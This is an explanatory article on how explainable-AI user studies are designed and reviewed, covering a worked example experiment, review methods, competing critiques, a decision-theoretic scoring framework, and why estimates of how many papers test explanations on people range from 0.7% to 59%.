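# What systematic reviews show about the design of explainable AI user studies

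## How a user study of AI explanations works and how reviews catalogue it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many current models compute their answers from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model gave an answer just by looking at those numbers. Researchers have therefore built techniques that show an explanation with the answer, such as a list of the factors that mattered or a comparable past case. To find out whether these explanations help people, researchers run user studies, in which they show people AI explanations and record the participants' answers, behaviour or opinions.

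Well over a hundred user studies of AI explanations now exist, on tasks that range from diagnosing patients to choosing medicine for imaginary aliens. They come from several research communities with different habits, so you can learn little about how the others worked by reading one. Researchers therefore write mapping reviews, in which they collect the studies systematically and record the design of each without averaging the results. These reviews are easier to follow if you first see how a single study works.

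### What participants see

Take a bank's model that reads a loan application and recommends refusal. The applicant earns $40,000, owes $15,000 and has missed two payments in the past year. An explanation of that recommendation could take several forms:

- Feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the prediction: the missed payments strongly towards refusal, the debt somewhat, a steady job slightly the other way.
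- An example-based explanation shows past applicants with similar files and what became of them.
- A rule states a condition that is enough for the result, such as "two or more missed payments and debt above a third of income: refuse".
- A counterfactual names a change that would flip the answer, such as an income $10,000 higher.
- A natural-language explanation gives the grounds in a sentence or two, which either a model or a human expert writes.
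- A concept-based explanation appeals to an idea that people already have, here perhaps "unstable finances". It is more at home with images, where the concepts are objects or shapes.

These categories come from two surveys, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022). Many interfaces also show a confidence score, such as "78% sure". The score gives the model's confidence in a prediction without explaining the prediction, and Lai and colleagues put it in a separate category.

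Participants usually see stored predictions and explanations instead of using a live model. Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025), in *WebXAII*, describe software for hosting these experiments that only displays such stored material, as text or images, and they regard this as normal practice. Researchers can therefore choose in advance which of the AI's successes and failures participants will see.

### One experiment from recruitment to outcome

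Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made heavy use of that freedom because they wanted a setting in which the person and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. They had noticed that many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in nearly all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the person working with it. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

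Their participants judged whether a beer review or an Amazon book review was mostly positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. In a pilot, unassisted workers labelled 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The researchers then picked 50 reviews of each type. Their language model, RoBERTa, was right on 42 of the 50 in each set, or 84%. On 20 LSAT questions the model scored 65%, against 67% for people in the pilot. The 84% describes only the reviews the researchers selected, not RoBERTa's accuracy in general. Below, "AI accuracy" always means the share of cases shown to participants on which the AI's advice is correct.

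The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only workers in the United States with a good record on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. For the review tasks, participants read an introduction and then had to label four of six practice reviews correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each person who passed to one condition. Everyone in a task labelled the 50 reviews one at a time in the same order, learned after each one whether they had got it right, and then completed a short survey. The researchers excluded anyone whose median time was under two seconds a review, or who gave every review the same label.

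The groups differed in the help they saw on the screen. In every assisted condition, the AI, called "Marvin", appeared above the button for its recommended answer, with a confidence score underneath. One group saw only this. Other groups also saw highlights in the review, marking the words that counted most towards the recommended answer or towards each of the two answers. An adaptive version added the highlights for the second answer only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold (89.2% for beer reviews). The highlights came from LIME, a feature-attribution technique that alters parts of the input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as importance scores. Another group saw the adaptive version with phrases that one of the paper's authors had picked as the "expert". For the LSAT questions, no automatic method gave reasonable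 explanations, so an author wrote all of them with the help of a test-preparation book.

The main outcome was the accuracy of the final decision. On beer reviews, people who saw Marvin's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, ahead of both the AI (84%) and unassisted people (82% in this comparison). People who also saw highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain over the confidence score on book reviews or LSAT questions either. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it lowered accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions but improved it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, so participants learned to discount its recommendations.

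Each person in this experiment encountered only one version of Marvin, which makes it a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions in turn. Rong and colleagues found that slightly over 55% of the user studies they surveyed were between-subjects and around 30% were within-subjects, while the rest mixed the two. The choice depends partly on how many participants are available. Within-subjects designs need fewer because they compare people with themselves, which helps when the participants are radiologists and only five are available. However, participants carry what they learn in one condition into the next. *CoAX* (2026), an experiment with 335 participants, combines the two designs. Each person saw only one type of explanation, "to avoid learning effects", but took the test both with and without it.

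### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Study tasks range from labelling beer reviews to reading X-rays, and the field's standard terms for this difference come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit lay participants and larger samples. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead, researchers compute a proxy for explanation quality, such as how few features the explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model is interpretable, though they also allow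 it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

The middle level covers very different things. One of its standard tests is forward simulation, in which participants predict what the AI will output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants looked at time-series plots under a heatmap and guessed whether the AI would output Class A or Class B. They did 20 training trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The score was the share of guesses that matched the AI's output, so someone could get full marks without knowing whether the AI was correct. Bansal and colleagues deliberately avoided such tests, arguing that they can mislead about what will help people make good decisions.

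Their own study is usually easiest to place at the middle level too, since it used crowd workers on tasks that need no expertise. The fit is imperfect because the reviews the workers labelled were genuine, and crowd workers do label text for pay. The three levels combine who the participants are with how close the task is to real use, and a study can be realistic in one respect but not the other. Reviewers can compare studies better if they record the two separately.

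### From search string to summary table

A mapping review starts with a search. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months with a professional librarian refining their search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. One search string collected papers with terms like "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning" in the title or abstract. A narrower string also required a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview".

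A small difference in search terms can exclude a large study. The word "study" is not on that second list, and the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper mentions "user studies" but contains no other phrase that fits, so the narrower search misses an experiment that recruited 1,626 people. Rong and colleagues looked for at least one term from an "explainable AI" group and one from a "user study" group. Their search does find the paper, because their keywords include "participant". Lai and colleagues instead went through the proceedings of selected conferences from 2018 to 2021, then followed up references and citations.

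Reviewers then screen the search results against inclusion criteria, normally reading titles and abstracts first and full texts afterwards. The papers that remain are the review's corpus. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, began with 729 search results. They kept full peer-reviewed papers, then those with human participants and a decision to make, and finally those that measured in behaviour whether people followed AI advice when they should. That left 22. They also checked the reference lists of those papers for any the search had missed, a step called snowballing, and found nothing new. Their procedure follows PRISMA, a guideline for reporting how a systematic review found and selected its papers, as does that of Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*. Zhang, An and colleagues give examples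 of papers they rejected, including a study of explanations for drone algorithms that involved human evaluators but, in their judgement, had no bearing on what users need or perceive.

Reviewers then read the papers and code them, which means assigning each study a value on each of a fixed set of fields, using a codebook that defines the values. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, three people each coded a third of the papers and checked one another's work. Lai and colleagues had one author extract the raw details, and the whole team discussed how to group them. Raees and Papangelis left the coding to the first author but published it for others to inspect.

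A second reader is useful because the entries require more judgement than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues' codebook sorts participants' knowledge of AI or of the subject into expert, novice, uninitiated and unreported, but it is unclear which category fits a Mechanical Turk worker reading about beer. Even sample size can be hard to record. Bansal and colleagues report that 35% of their 508 LSAT recruits, or about 178 people, passed the screening and finished. They also report 100 participants per condition, but there were at least four conditions, so both figures cannot be right.

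Reviews can also contain mistakes. Lai and colleagues' summary tables correctly list the experiment under RoBERTa, but they also list it under generalized additive models, a simpler family of models that Bansal and colleagues mention only when discussing someone else's success in healthcare. It looks like a harmless slip, but anyone counting model types from the tables would repeat the error.

The most useful fields for comparing these studies are task domain, explanation method, participant pool, outcome measure and AI accuracy. Here is the Bansal experiment coded on these five fields, with Lai and colleagues' labels for the domains.

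| Field | Beer and book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task domain | Generic (review sentiment) | Education |
| Explanation method | Feature attribution (LIME highlights); phrases picked by an author | Natural-language arguments written by an author |
| Participant pool | Lay participants: US Mechanical Turk workers, about 100 per condition | Same pool; reported numbers conflict |
| Outcome measure | Accuracy of the final decision; also agreement with the AI and survey ratings | Same |
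| AI accuracy | 84% of 50 reviews | 65% of 20 questions |

This one paper needs two columns, so a reviewer who counts papers will get different totals from one who counts tasks. Reviews also differ in which fields they include. Lai and colleagues' table of models has a place for RoBERTa but not for the 84% accuracy, even though matching the AI's accuracy to people's was the point of the experiment. They do record that participants got feedback after every answer, which the five fields leave out.

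A meta-analyst would take the result from the same paper, convert it to a common unit, and average it with the results of other studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Haag did this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, using data from 4,589 participants, to try to reconcile studies that found improvements with others that found no effect or harm.

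A common unit is the standardised mean difference, which is the average in the explanation group minus the average in the comparison group, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For beer reviews, comparing highlights for the recommended answer with the confidence score alone gives (0.88 − 0.89) / 0.055, or about −0.18, a slight and statistically insignificant disadvantage. Comparing the same highlights with unassisted workers gives (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.076, or about +0.8, which most researchers would call a large benefit. Both figures are rough because the published averages are rounded, but rounding does not explain the change of sign. The second figure is higher because it also includes the effect of the AI's advice.

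## Four views of what is wrong with the evidence

Almost everyone who has reviewed these studies is unhappy with them, but for different reasons. Some reviewers think there are too few studies. Others think the studies measure too many different things, use the wrong people and tasks, or never establish what a good decision would have been. Each group of reviewers proposes a remedy, and the remedies compete for the same researchers and participants.

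### Too few papers test on people

Suh and colleagues, whose search found human tests in fewer than 1% of explainability papers, think the main problem is the lack of such tests. They see an explanation as a message to a person, and nobody can know whether that person understood it without checking. Many of the papers they read without human tests treated explainability as obvious because the explanation was short or in plain language, but people often misunderstand short texts in their own language. Involving experts in the design doesn't remove the need for testing, since experts can badly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped to build.

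Suh and colleagues compare explanations to drugs, which a pharmaceutical company would not sell based only on biological theory, simulations and mouse trials, however much it believed in them. They therefore want authors to test explanations with the intended users, and reviewers to challenge papers that claim explainability without evidence. Some researchers object that human samples are biased and hard to assemble. Suh and colleagues reply that standard machine-learning datasets have the same problems, and researchers use them anyway.

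The drug comparison supports testing before use better than it supports testing before publication. Drug companies run trials on the few compounds that survive cheaper tests, and a paper proposing a new explanation method may be closer to early lab work than to a drug ready for sale. Suh and colleagues also have doubts about the existing tests. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative, such as one containing grammatical errors, so more studies like these would not help much.

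### Studies that do not add up

Lai and colleagues are more concerned that existing studies cover so many kinds of task that results are hard to carry from one to another. Researchers often don't say why they chose a task or how the choice limits their conclusions. For example, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and labelling a beer review both count as decisions with AI help, but most people can label the review by reading it, whereas nobody knows at the time whether the defendant will reoffend. An explanation could easily help with one task and be useless for the other. Lai and colleagues want frameworks for describing such differences, so that researchers can tell whether results that seem to conflict really do.

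The measures vary too. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) calls the field "rather chaotic and unstructured" and warns that researchers may copy unsound practices. Raees and Papangelis want consensus on how to measure whether people follow AI advice when they should. Zhang and colleagues ask only for standard reporting guidelines, because papers often leave out who the participants were, what they did or what the researchers measured.

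The beer-review experiment is a good argument for this view. The same highlights looked slightly harmful or very helpful depending on the comparison group, so two teams using different ones can seem to disagree even if their participants behave identically.

Reporting guidelines would have few drawbacks. Shared tasks and measures are riskier, because researchers can standardise on bad ones. If everyone had settled early on forward simulation, in which participants predict an AI's output, there might now be a hundred comparable studies of how well people do this and very few of whether explanations help them make decisions.

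### Studies unlike real use

Even comparable studies could all be unrealistic in the same way. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on reliance mostly does not replicate realistic decisions. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) audited 607 papers for their position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* and concluded that most of the studies poorly represent real users and settings.

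This complaint has most force in medicine. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that current evaluations of clinical AI often miss when it is and is not useful to clinicians. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, likewise find too little validation in real-world settings. What an explanation can add depends on what the person already knows and what else they could do. A radiologist might see that a heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of a scan, while a crowd worker would have to trust it. The radiologist can also order another scan or ask a colleague. A study whose participants lack this expertise and these options could get even the direction of an explanation's effect wrong.

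Pičulin and colleagues also complain that most studies lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed a placebo-controlled experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Highlights from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlights on random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights, a reader would probably have credited LIME with the full 10 points.

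Pičulin and colleagues propose higher standards for user studies, more recognition for good ones, and less reliance on evaluation without people. Recognition matters because realistic studies are slow. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a series of time-consuming studies on the real-world uses that had motivated popular explanation methods. The methods did not improve people's performance.

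### Studies that never define a good decision

Even a realistic study can leave it unclear what participants should have done. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions, for example by concluding that they relied too much on the AI. Only 10 of the 39 had, in at least one condition, given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues think it makes little sense to fault people for missing the best decision when they weren't given the information to identify it. They also object to judging decisions by their outcomes, since taking an umbrella when rain is likely isn't a mistake just because the day stays dry.

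A fully specified decision problem has four parts. Take a bank officer deciding on 100 loan applications:

- The possible states of the world: each applicant will either repay or default. Here 80 will repay and 20 will default.
- The available actions: approve or refuse.
- The payoff for each combination: the bank gains $1,000 if it approves someone who repays, loses $3,000 if it approves someone who defaults, and gets nothing if it refuses.
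- The information shown, and how it relates to the states: the officer sees the file and the AI's recommendation. Suppose that the only useful thing in the file that the AI neglects is whether the applicant has a steady job.

| What the officer sees | Applicants | Repay | Default | Payoff if all approved | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 75 | 70 | 5 | $55,000 | Approve |
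| AI recommends refusal, steady job | 8 | 7 | 1 | $4,000 | Approve |
| AI recommends refusal, no steady job | 17 | 3 | 14 | −$39,000 | Refuse |

An officer who has no information about the applicants has to treat them all alike. Refusing everyone yields zero, and approving everyone yields 80 × $1,000 − 20 × $3,000 = $20,000, or $200 per application, which is the no-information baseline. An officer who sees only the AI's recommendation should follow it, which yields $55,000, or $550 per application. An officer who also uses the file should approve the eight applicants with steady jobs as well, which raises the total to $59,000, or $590 per application.

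That $590 is the best attainable score. Approving exactly the 80 people who will repay would yield $800 per application, but nobody has the information to do that. In general, the best attainable score is

R = Σᵥ p(v) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

where v is what the person sees, a is an action, s is a state and u is the payoff. For everything the officer might see, you pick the action with the highest expected payoff, and then you average over how often each case comes up.

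The payoff changes what counts as a good decision. With these numbers, approval is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above 75%, because 0.75 × $1,000 = 0.25 × $3,000. The officer should refuse someone with a 70% chance of repaying, although that person will probably repay. A study participant who hasn't been told the payoffs and only tries to guess correctly whether the person will repay would approve the loan. The researcher can't call that answer biased, because the participant is solving a different problem.

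The example also shows a problem with the usual definition of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. The AI is wrong about 15 applicants: the 5 defaulters it would approve and the 10 repayers it would refuse. The best possible officer still follows the AI on 8 of those 15, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from cases where the advice is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the related argument that the current definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions.

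Guo and colleagues prove that the usual kind of explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker. The software computes the explanation from the file and the prediction, so an officer who has both, and knows exactly how they relate to repayment, learns nothing new from it. The ideal officer earns $590 with or without it. Researchers who show people explanations are therefore assuming that people do not make full use of the information they already have, which is usually a safe assumption. For example, a real officer who reads that the AI recommended refusal because of missed payments might notice that it had neglected the steady job.

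Guo and colleagues suggest measuring three things, which are easy to work out for the loans:

- The theoretic value is the gap between the baseline and the best attainable score, here $590 − $200 = $390. If this is tiny, the task is a poor place to test any explanation.
- The human-complementary value is what remains after counting what people already manage. Suppose that officers with the AI but no explanation approve 78 applicants, of whom 7 default. They earn $500 per application, which leaves $90 for an explanation to unlock.
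- The behavioural value is what the explanation adds in an experiment. If it helps the officers avoid one more default and changes nothing else, they earn $530, so it adds $30, or a third of what was available.

In this example, a study that reported only accuracy would show a rise from 84% to 85%. Even the ideal officer gets only 91% right, but readers of that study might think accuracy could rise another 15 points.

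The remedy is to tell participants the payoffs and enough about how often each state occurs, score them by the rule they were given, and compare the result with the best attainable score. Guo and colleagues would also check that there is room for improvement before running the full experiment. They applied this check to the Bansal experiment and found that the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They say the check would have predicted the disappointing result, but they already knew that result, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. For text, the best attainable score also depends on how the researchers group similar reviews. If they treated every review as unique, the ideal decision-maker would know each answer and score 100%.

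Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised study without a specified problem can still show that AI help raised accuracy, but not that people decided badly. Their criticism therefore weakens claims about over-reliance more than it weakens a meta-analysis of average accuracy.

Another objection is that the payoff leaves out things people care about. A commenter on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagines a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being trans made their job less secure, and who therefore approves the loan. The bank's expected payoff may fall, but many people would say the explanation had worked. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researcher may have specified the wrong problem, but doubts that this is why so many studies are vague about their goals.

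### Where the remedies compete

Many of these demands are compatible. A single study of radiologists could report its participants properly, use an established measure and state the payoffs. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) combine several of the demands. They think the field has been building methods before deciding what the methods are for. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, and it found that 77% proposed a new method while only 11% formally defined their goal. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

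In their checklist, they ask for a precise definition, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of whether the explanation matches what the model does, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Deep learning's methods also came before its theory, much of which is still missing, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive performance, and explainability has nothing similar. This seems right to the extent that user studies have failed to provide such a measure.

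The conflicts appear when time and money are limited. A standard task is most useful if many teams can run it, which favours tasks that lay participants can do. A task that is realistic for radiologists is no use for studying loan officers. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark for this reason and ask each study to specify its task, users and success criteria instead. That would help a meta-analyst sort the studies, but there might still be only one study of each kind.

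Researchers face a similar choice between more studies and better ones. If reviewers demanded a human test for every new method, many researchers would probably recruit a dozen students and hand out a questionnaire, and Pičulin and colleagues would object to such studies. But if the same effort went into a few trials with professionals, most methods would remain untested. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers check an automated score against people's performance on a particular task, then use it to complement further human tests with less effort. The check that Guo and colleagues propose could also save effort by ruling out tasks on which no explanation could help much.

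Realism can also conflict with precision. The loan problem is easy to specify because its payoffs are in dollars. A doctor deciding on a biopsy has to weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed disease, and doctors may weigh them differently. Guo and colleagues can calculate the worst case over a range of payoffs, but a researcher who gives doctors one payoff to maximise has replaced their usual goals with the experiment's. Hullman and colleagues accept this and say that extrapolating from a controlled experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith". Sivaraman and colleagues would presumably prefer studies that require less extrapolation.

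### What would settle the disagreement

How much each remedy is worth depends on some factual questions:

- Do lay participants on simplified tasks respond to explanations in the same way as professionals at work? If so, the cheap studies are good enough and the field could standardise on them.
- Can an automated score predict which explanations will help people with a given task? If it can, testing every new method on people is less urgent than Suh and colleagues think.
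- When two studies disagree, how much of the disagreement disappears once they use the same comparison group and measure?
- Does telling participants the payoffs and how often each state occurs change what they do? If it barely matters, researchers can still learn a fair amount from underspecified studies.
- How many of the tasks that researchers have used left room for an explanation to help? If few did, many of the null results tell us more about the tasks than about the explanations.

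## How many papers test explanations on people, and why the counts differ

Reviewers have variously found that 0.7%, 11%, 22% and 59% of explainability papers include a test on people. These figures could all be correct, because each team looked at different papers and had its own rule for what qualified. How urgent the need for more user studies seems depends partly on which figure you use.

### Where the 0.7% comes from

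Suh and colleagues report the lowest figure, from the largest collection. Their broad search of Scopus, which excluded reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English, returned 18,254 papers from the past decade, about a quarter of them preprints. Adding the filter for phrases like "human evaluation" or "user interview" cut these to 253.

Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, such as philosophical arguments about explainability, which left 237. Of these, 128 tested explanations on people and 109 didn't. Some of the 109 claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared the method's output with labels people had produced earlier, or trained the model on human data, but Suh and colleagues accepted neither as a test. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

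Among the relevant papers the team scored, 54% included a test on people. The 0.7% figure assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything on people. Suh and colleagues write as if they had checked this, saying that for every 1,000 explainability papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide evidence from people. But all 128 validated papers come from the group that does mention humans, and the team didn't score the rest. In a news article about the work, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the team's employer, presented this as a finding about "approximately 1,000 papers" that never mention humans, and gave the number of validated papers as 126. According to the same article, the researchers had expected a share of 30% or 40%.

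The assumption is hard to believe, because the filter rejects abstracts that mention only a "user study" or "participants", such as the one for the beer-review experiment. It also rejects any paper whose authors ran a small test but didn't mention it in the abstract.

Other reviewers have found far more studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies of saliency maps alone, which are heatmaps showing the parts of an image that mattered to a model. That many studies of one kind of explanation for one kind of data would be surprising if only 128 papers in the whole field had tested explanations on people. Pičulin and colleagues audited 607 explainability papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

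Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3%, but this isn't an estimate of the true share, because the two teams collected their papers separately. Some of the 607 may be missing from the 18,254, for example because their abstracts use other terms, and both teams may have missed other user studies. The teams may also have counted different things. Suh and colleagues looked for tests of the method that a paper proposed, but a paper can include a user study of someone else's method. The comparison does show that 128 is much too low as a count of explainability papers with user studies.

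Suh and colleagues anticipated this sort of objection, and reply that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have a human test. That is a reasonable defence of their main complaint, since 7% would still be low for a field whose papers so often promise to make AI understandable to people. It doesn't defend the "fewer than 1%" in their title. They also assume that the error is no larger than tenfold, which nobody can know without looking at the papers that the filter rejected.

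### Why other teams got 11%, 22% and 59%

The best-known older figure, that about one in five papers includes a user study, comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers at twelve AI conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar items left 494, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. Their statistics on evaluation cover only the 312 that introduced a new method. About 69 of these (22%) had a user study, and a third relied only on examples that looked convincing. Between 2016 and 2020 the share relying only on such examples tended to fall, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

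If 22% of Suh and colleagues' papers had a human test, there would be about 4,000 such papers, and their filter would have missed 97% of them. The filter is poor, but probably not that poor, so some of the gap must come from the kinds of papers that the two teams collected. Nauta and colleagues calculated their percentage from papers that introduced a new explanation method, which gives researchers something to test. Suh and colleagues included every paper with the right words in the abstract. That could include, for example, an engineering paper on predicting pump failures that adds a standard feature-attribution chart. They accept that some work, such as using explanations for scientific discovery, probably doesn't need a broad human test. They believe that such papers are a small minority, but they haven't counted them.

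Nauta and colleagues also used each paper's main text to categorise it, so they could find user studies that the abstract didn't mention. They ignored appendices, so their count would be slightly too low if some authors reported user studies only there.

The 59% comes from Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, who narrowed 303 papers from 2008 to 2018 down to 62. They included work on robots and software agents that explain their own behaviour, such as a robot that signals its intentions with coloured lights. They excluded work on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, so their figure is a poor guide to how often researchers test explanations of loan decisions or X-rays on people. In 59% of the papers the researchers ran a user study, in 9% they used only an algorithmic measure, and in 32% they did no evaluation. The high share of user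 studies is unsurprising, because a robot that works next to someone has an obvious user and many of these papers come from research on human-robot interaction. Anjomshoae and colleagues still criticised many of the user studies for using fairly simple scenarios.

The newest count comes from the 617 machine-learning conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify. About 11% claimed to include a user study with real people, which is roughly 65 papers. (The 607 papers of Pičulin and colleagues, by contrast, all have one.)

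Differences in which papers were counted could account for most of the apparent halving of the share since Nauta and colleagues' count. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision, language and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to a vision conference and a language conference from 2025, they got 19% and 20%. About a fifth of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' main set also concern mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, often for scientific reasons and with no outside user in mind.

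Counts from smaller sets of papers vary even more. Suh and colleagues cite a scan of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, none of which included empirical testing, and a review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, 8 of which included user testing. Nauta and colleagues mention a review by Nunes and Jannach in which 21% of 190 papers contained "any form of evaluation, except from toy examples". That figure includes evaluations without people, so it does not confirm the 22%.

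Percentages like these also change when later papers cite them. Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that Anjomshoae and colleagues found "only an informal user study" in 59% of papers and thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics in 9%. Anjomshoae and colleagues don't call the user studies informal, and their 9% refers to papers with algorithmic measures, so the later summary makes proper tests on people seem much rarer than they were. Naveed and colleagues also write that 23% of the research in Nauta and colleagues' review involved domain experts, but the original figure is 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of the papers.

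### How the reviewers assembled their collections

Most mapping reviews include only papers with user studies, so they can show how researchers design these studies but not what share of explainable AI papers include one. Reviewers still have to decide where to search and which studies to accept.

| Review | Where and when they looked | What a paper needed | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus, past decade | Explainability terms in title or abstract | 18,254 papers, 128 with a human test |
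| Nauta and colleagues | Twelve AI conferences, 2014–2020 | A method for explaining a model | 361 papers, 312 with a new method |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | Four databases, 2008–2018 | A robot or agent that explains its own behaviour | 62 papers |
| Lai and colleagues | Seven conferences on human-computer interaction, fairness and language technology, 2018–2021, plus references and citations | People making decisions with AI help, with or without explanations | "Over 80" or "over 100" papers |
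| Rong and colleagues | Nine conferences on human-computer interaction, fairness and AI, over five years | Explanations that people assess | 97 papers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight databases | A user study of explanations in an interactive information system | 121 studies in 100 articles |
| Raees and Papangelis | Scopus and the ACM Digital Library, 2018–2025 | A behavioural measure of appropriate reliance | 22 papers |

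Three other reviews are of similar size. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, cover 73 papers from various domains. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cover 82 in healthcare, and Raees and colleagues cover 56 on how people rely on AI advice.

Both paper counts for Lai and colleagues' review come from their preprint. The abstract gives the total as "over 100 papers", while the methods section describes cutting more than 130 candidates to "over 80". Lai and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have added papers later and updated only the abstract. Anyone calculating percentages from their tables has to choose a total. Ten papers, for example, would be 12.5% of 80 but 10% of 100.

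Lai and colleagues left out general AI conferences such as AAAI and NeurIPS, partly because few papers there involve human subjects and partly because they knew the language conferences well enough to go through every paper. This saved a lot of work, but their collection largely misses the user studies that machine-learning researchers add to papers about new methods. The review by Nauta and colleagues has the opposite gap because none of its twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, a field where researchers often publish a user study for its own sake. If one review found careful experiments and the other found quick ones, both could be accurate about the venues they searched.

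The inclusion rules matter at least as much. Lai and colleagues excluded studies of people who build or debug models, even though 53% of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave debugging as a goal of using explanations. Zhang and colleagues included "search" and "recommendation" in their search terms, so they were likely to find many recommender systems. They were also interested in explanations from systems without modern AI, such as warnings about phishing emails. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answer to match it. Their 22 papers therefore show how researchers measure appropriate reliance, but not how many researchers measure it.

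The reviews also overlap. Lai and colleagues and Rong and colleagues both searched CHI, CSCW, IUI and FAccT, four conferences that publish much of this research, for some of the same years. Where their findings agree, it may be because they read many of the same papers. Adding up the review sizes in the table would also count some papers twice.

### What would settle the true share

The missing information is how many of the 18,001 papers that Suh and colleagues filtered out contain a human test. Nobody needs to read them all. Suppose that a team drew 500 at random and read them in full:

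- If none had a human test, the share among the rejected papers would very likely be below about 0.6%, and the original figure would be roughly right.
- If about 15 did, the share would be around 3%, close to what the 607 papers suggest.
- If about 100 did, it would be around 20%, as in Nauta and colleagues' count.

Chance would shift these results by a few papers either way, or by up to about 18 in the last case, but the three would still be distinguishable. Suh and colleagues have already had three people score 253 papers. This would involve about twice as many, though reading each one in full would take longer.

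An easier check would be to run their filter on papers already known to contain user studies, such as the 97 of Rong and colleagues. If all 97 used the right explainability terms and 20 passed the filter, it would catch about a fifth of user studies, and the 128 would imply a total of roughly 620. That estimate would probably still be too low, because many of the 97 come from conferences where authors describe their experiments in the abstract.

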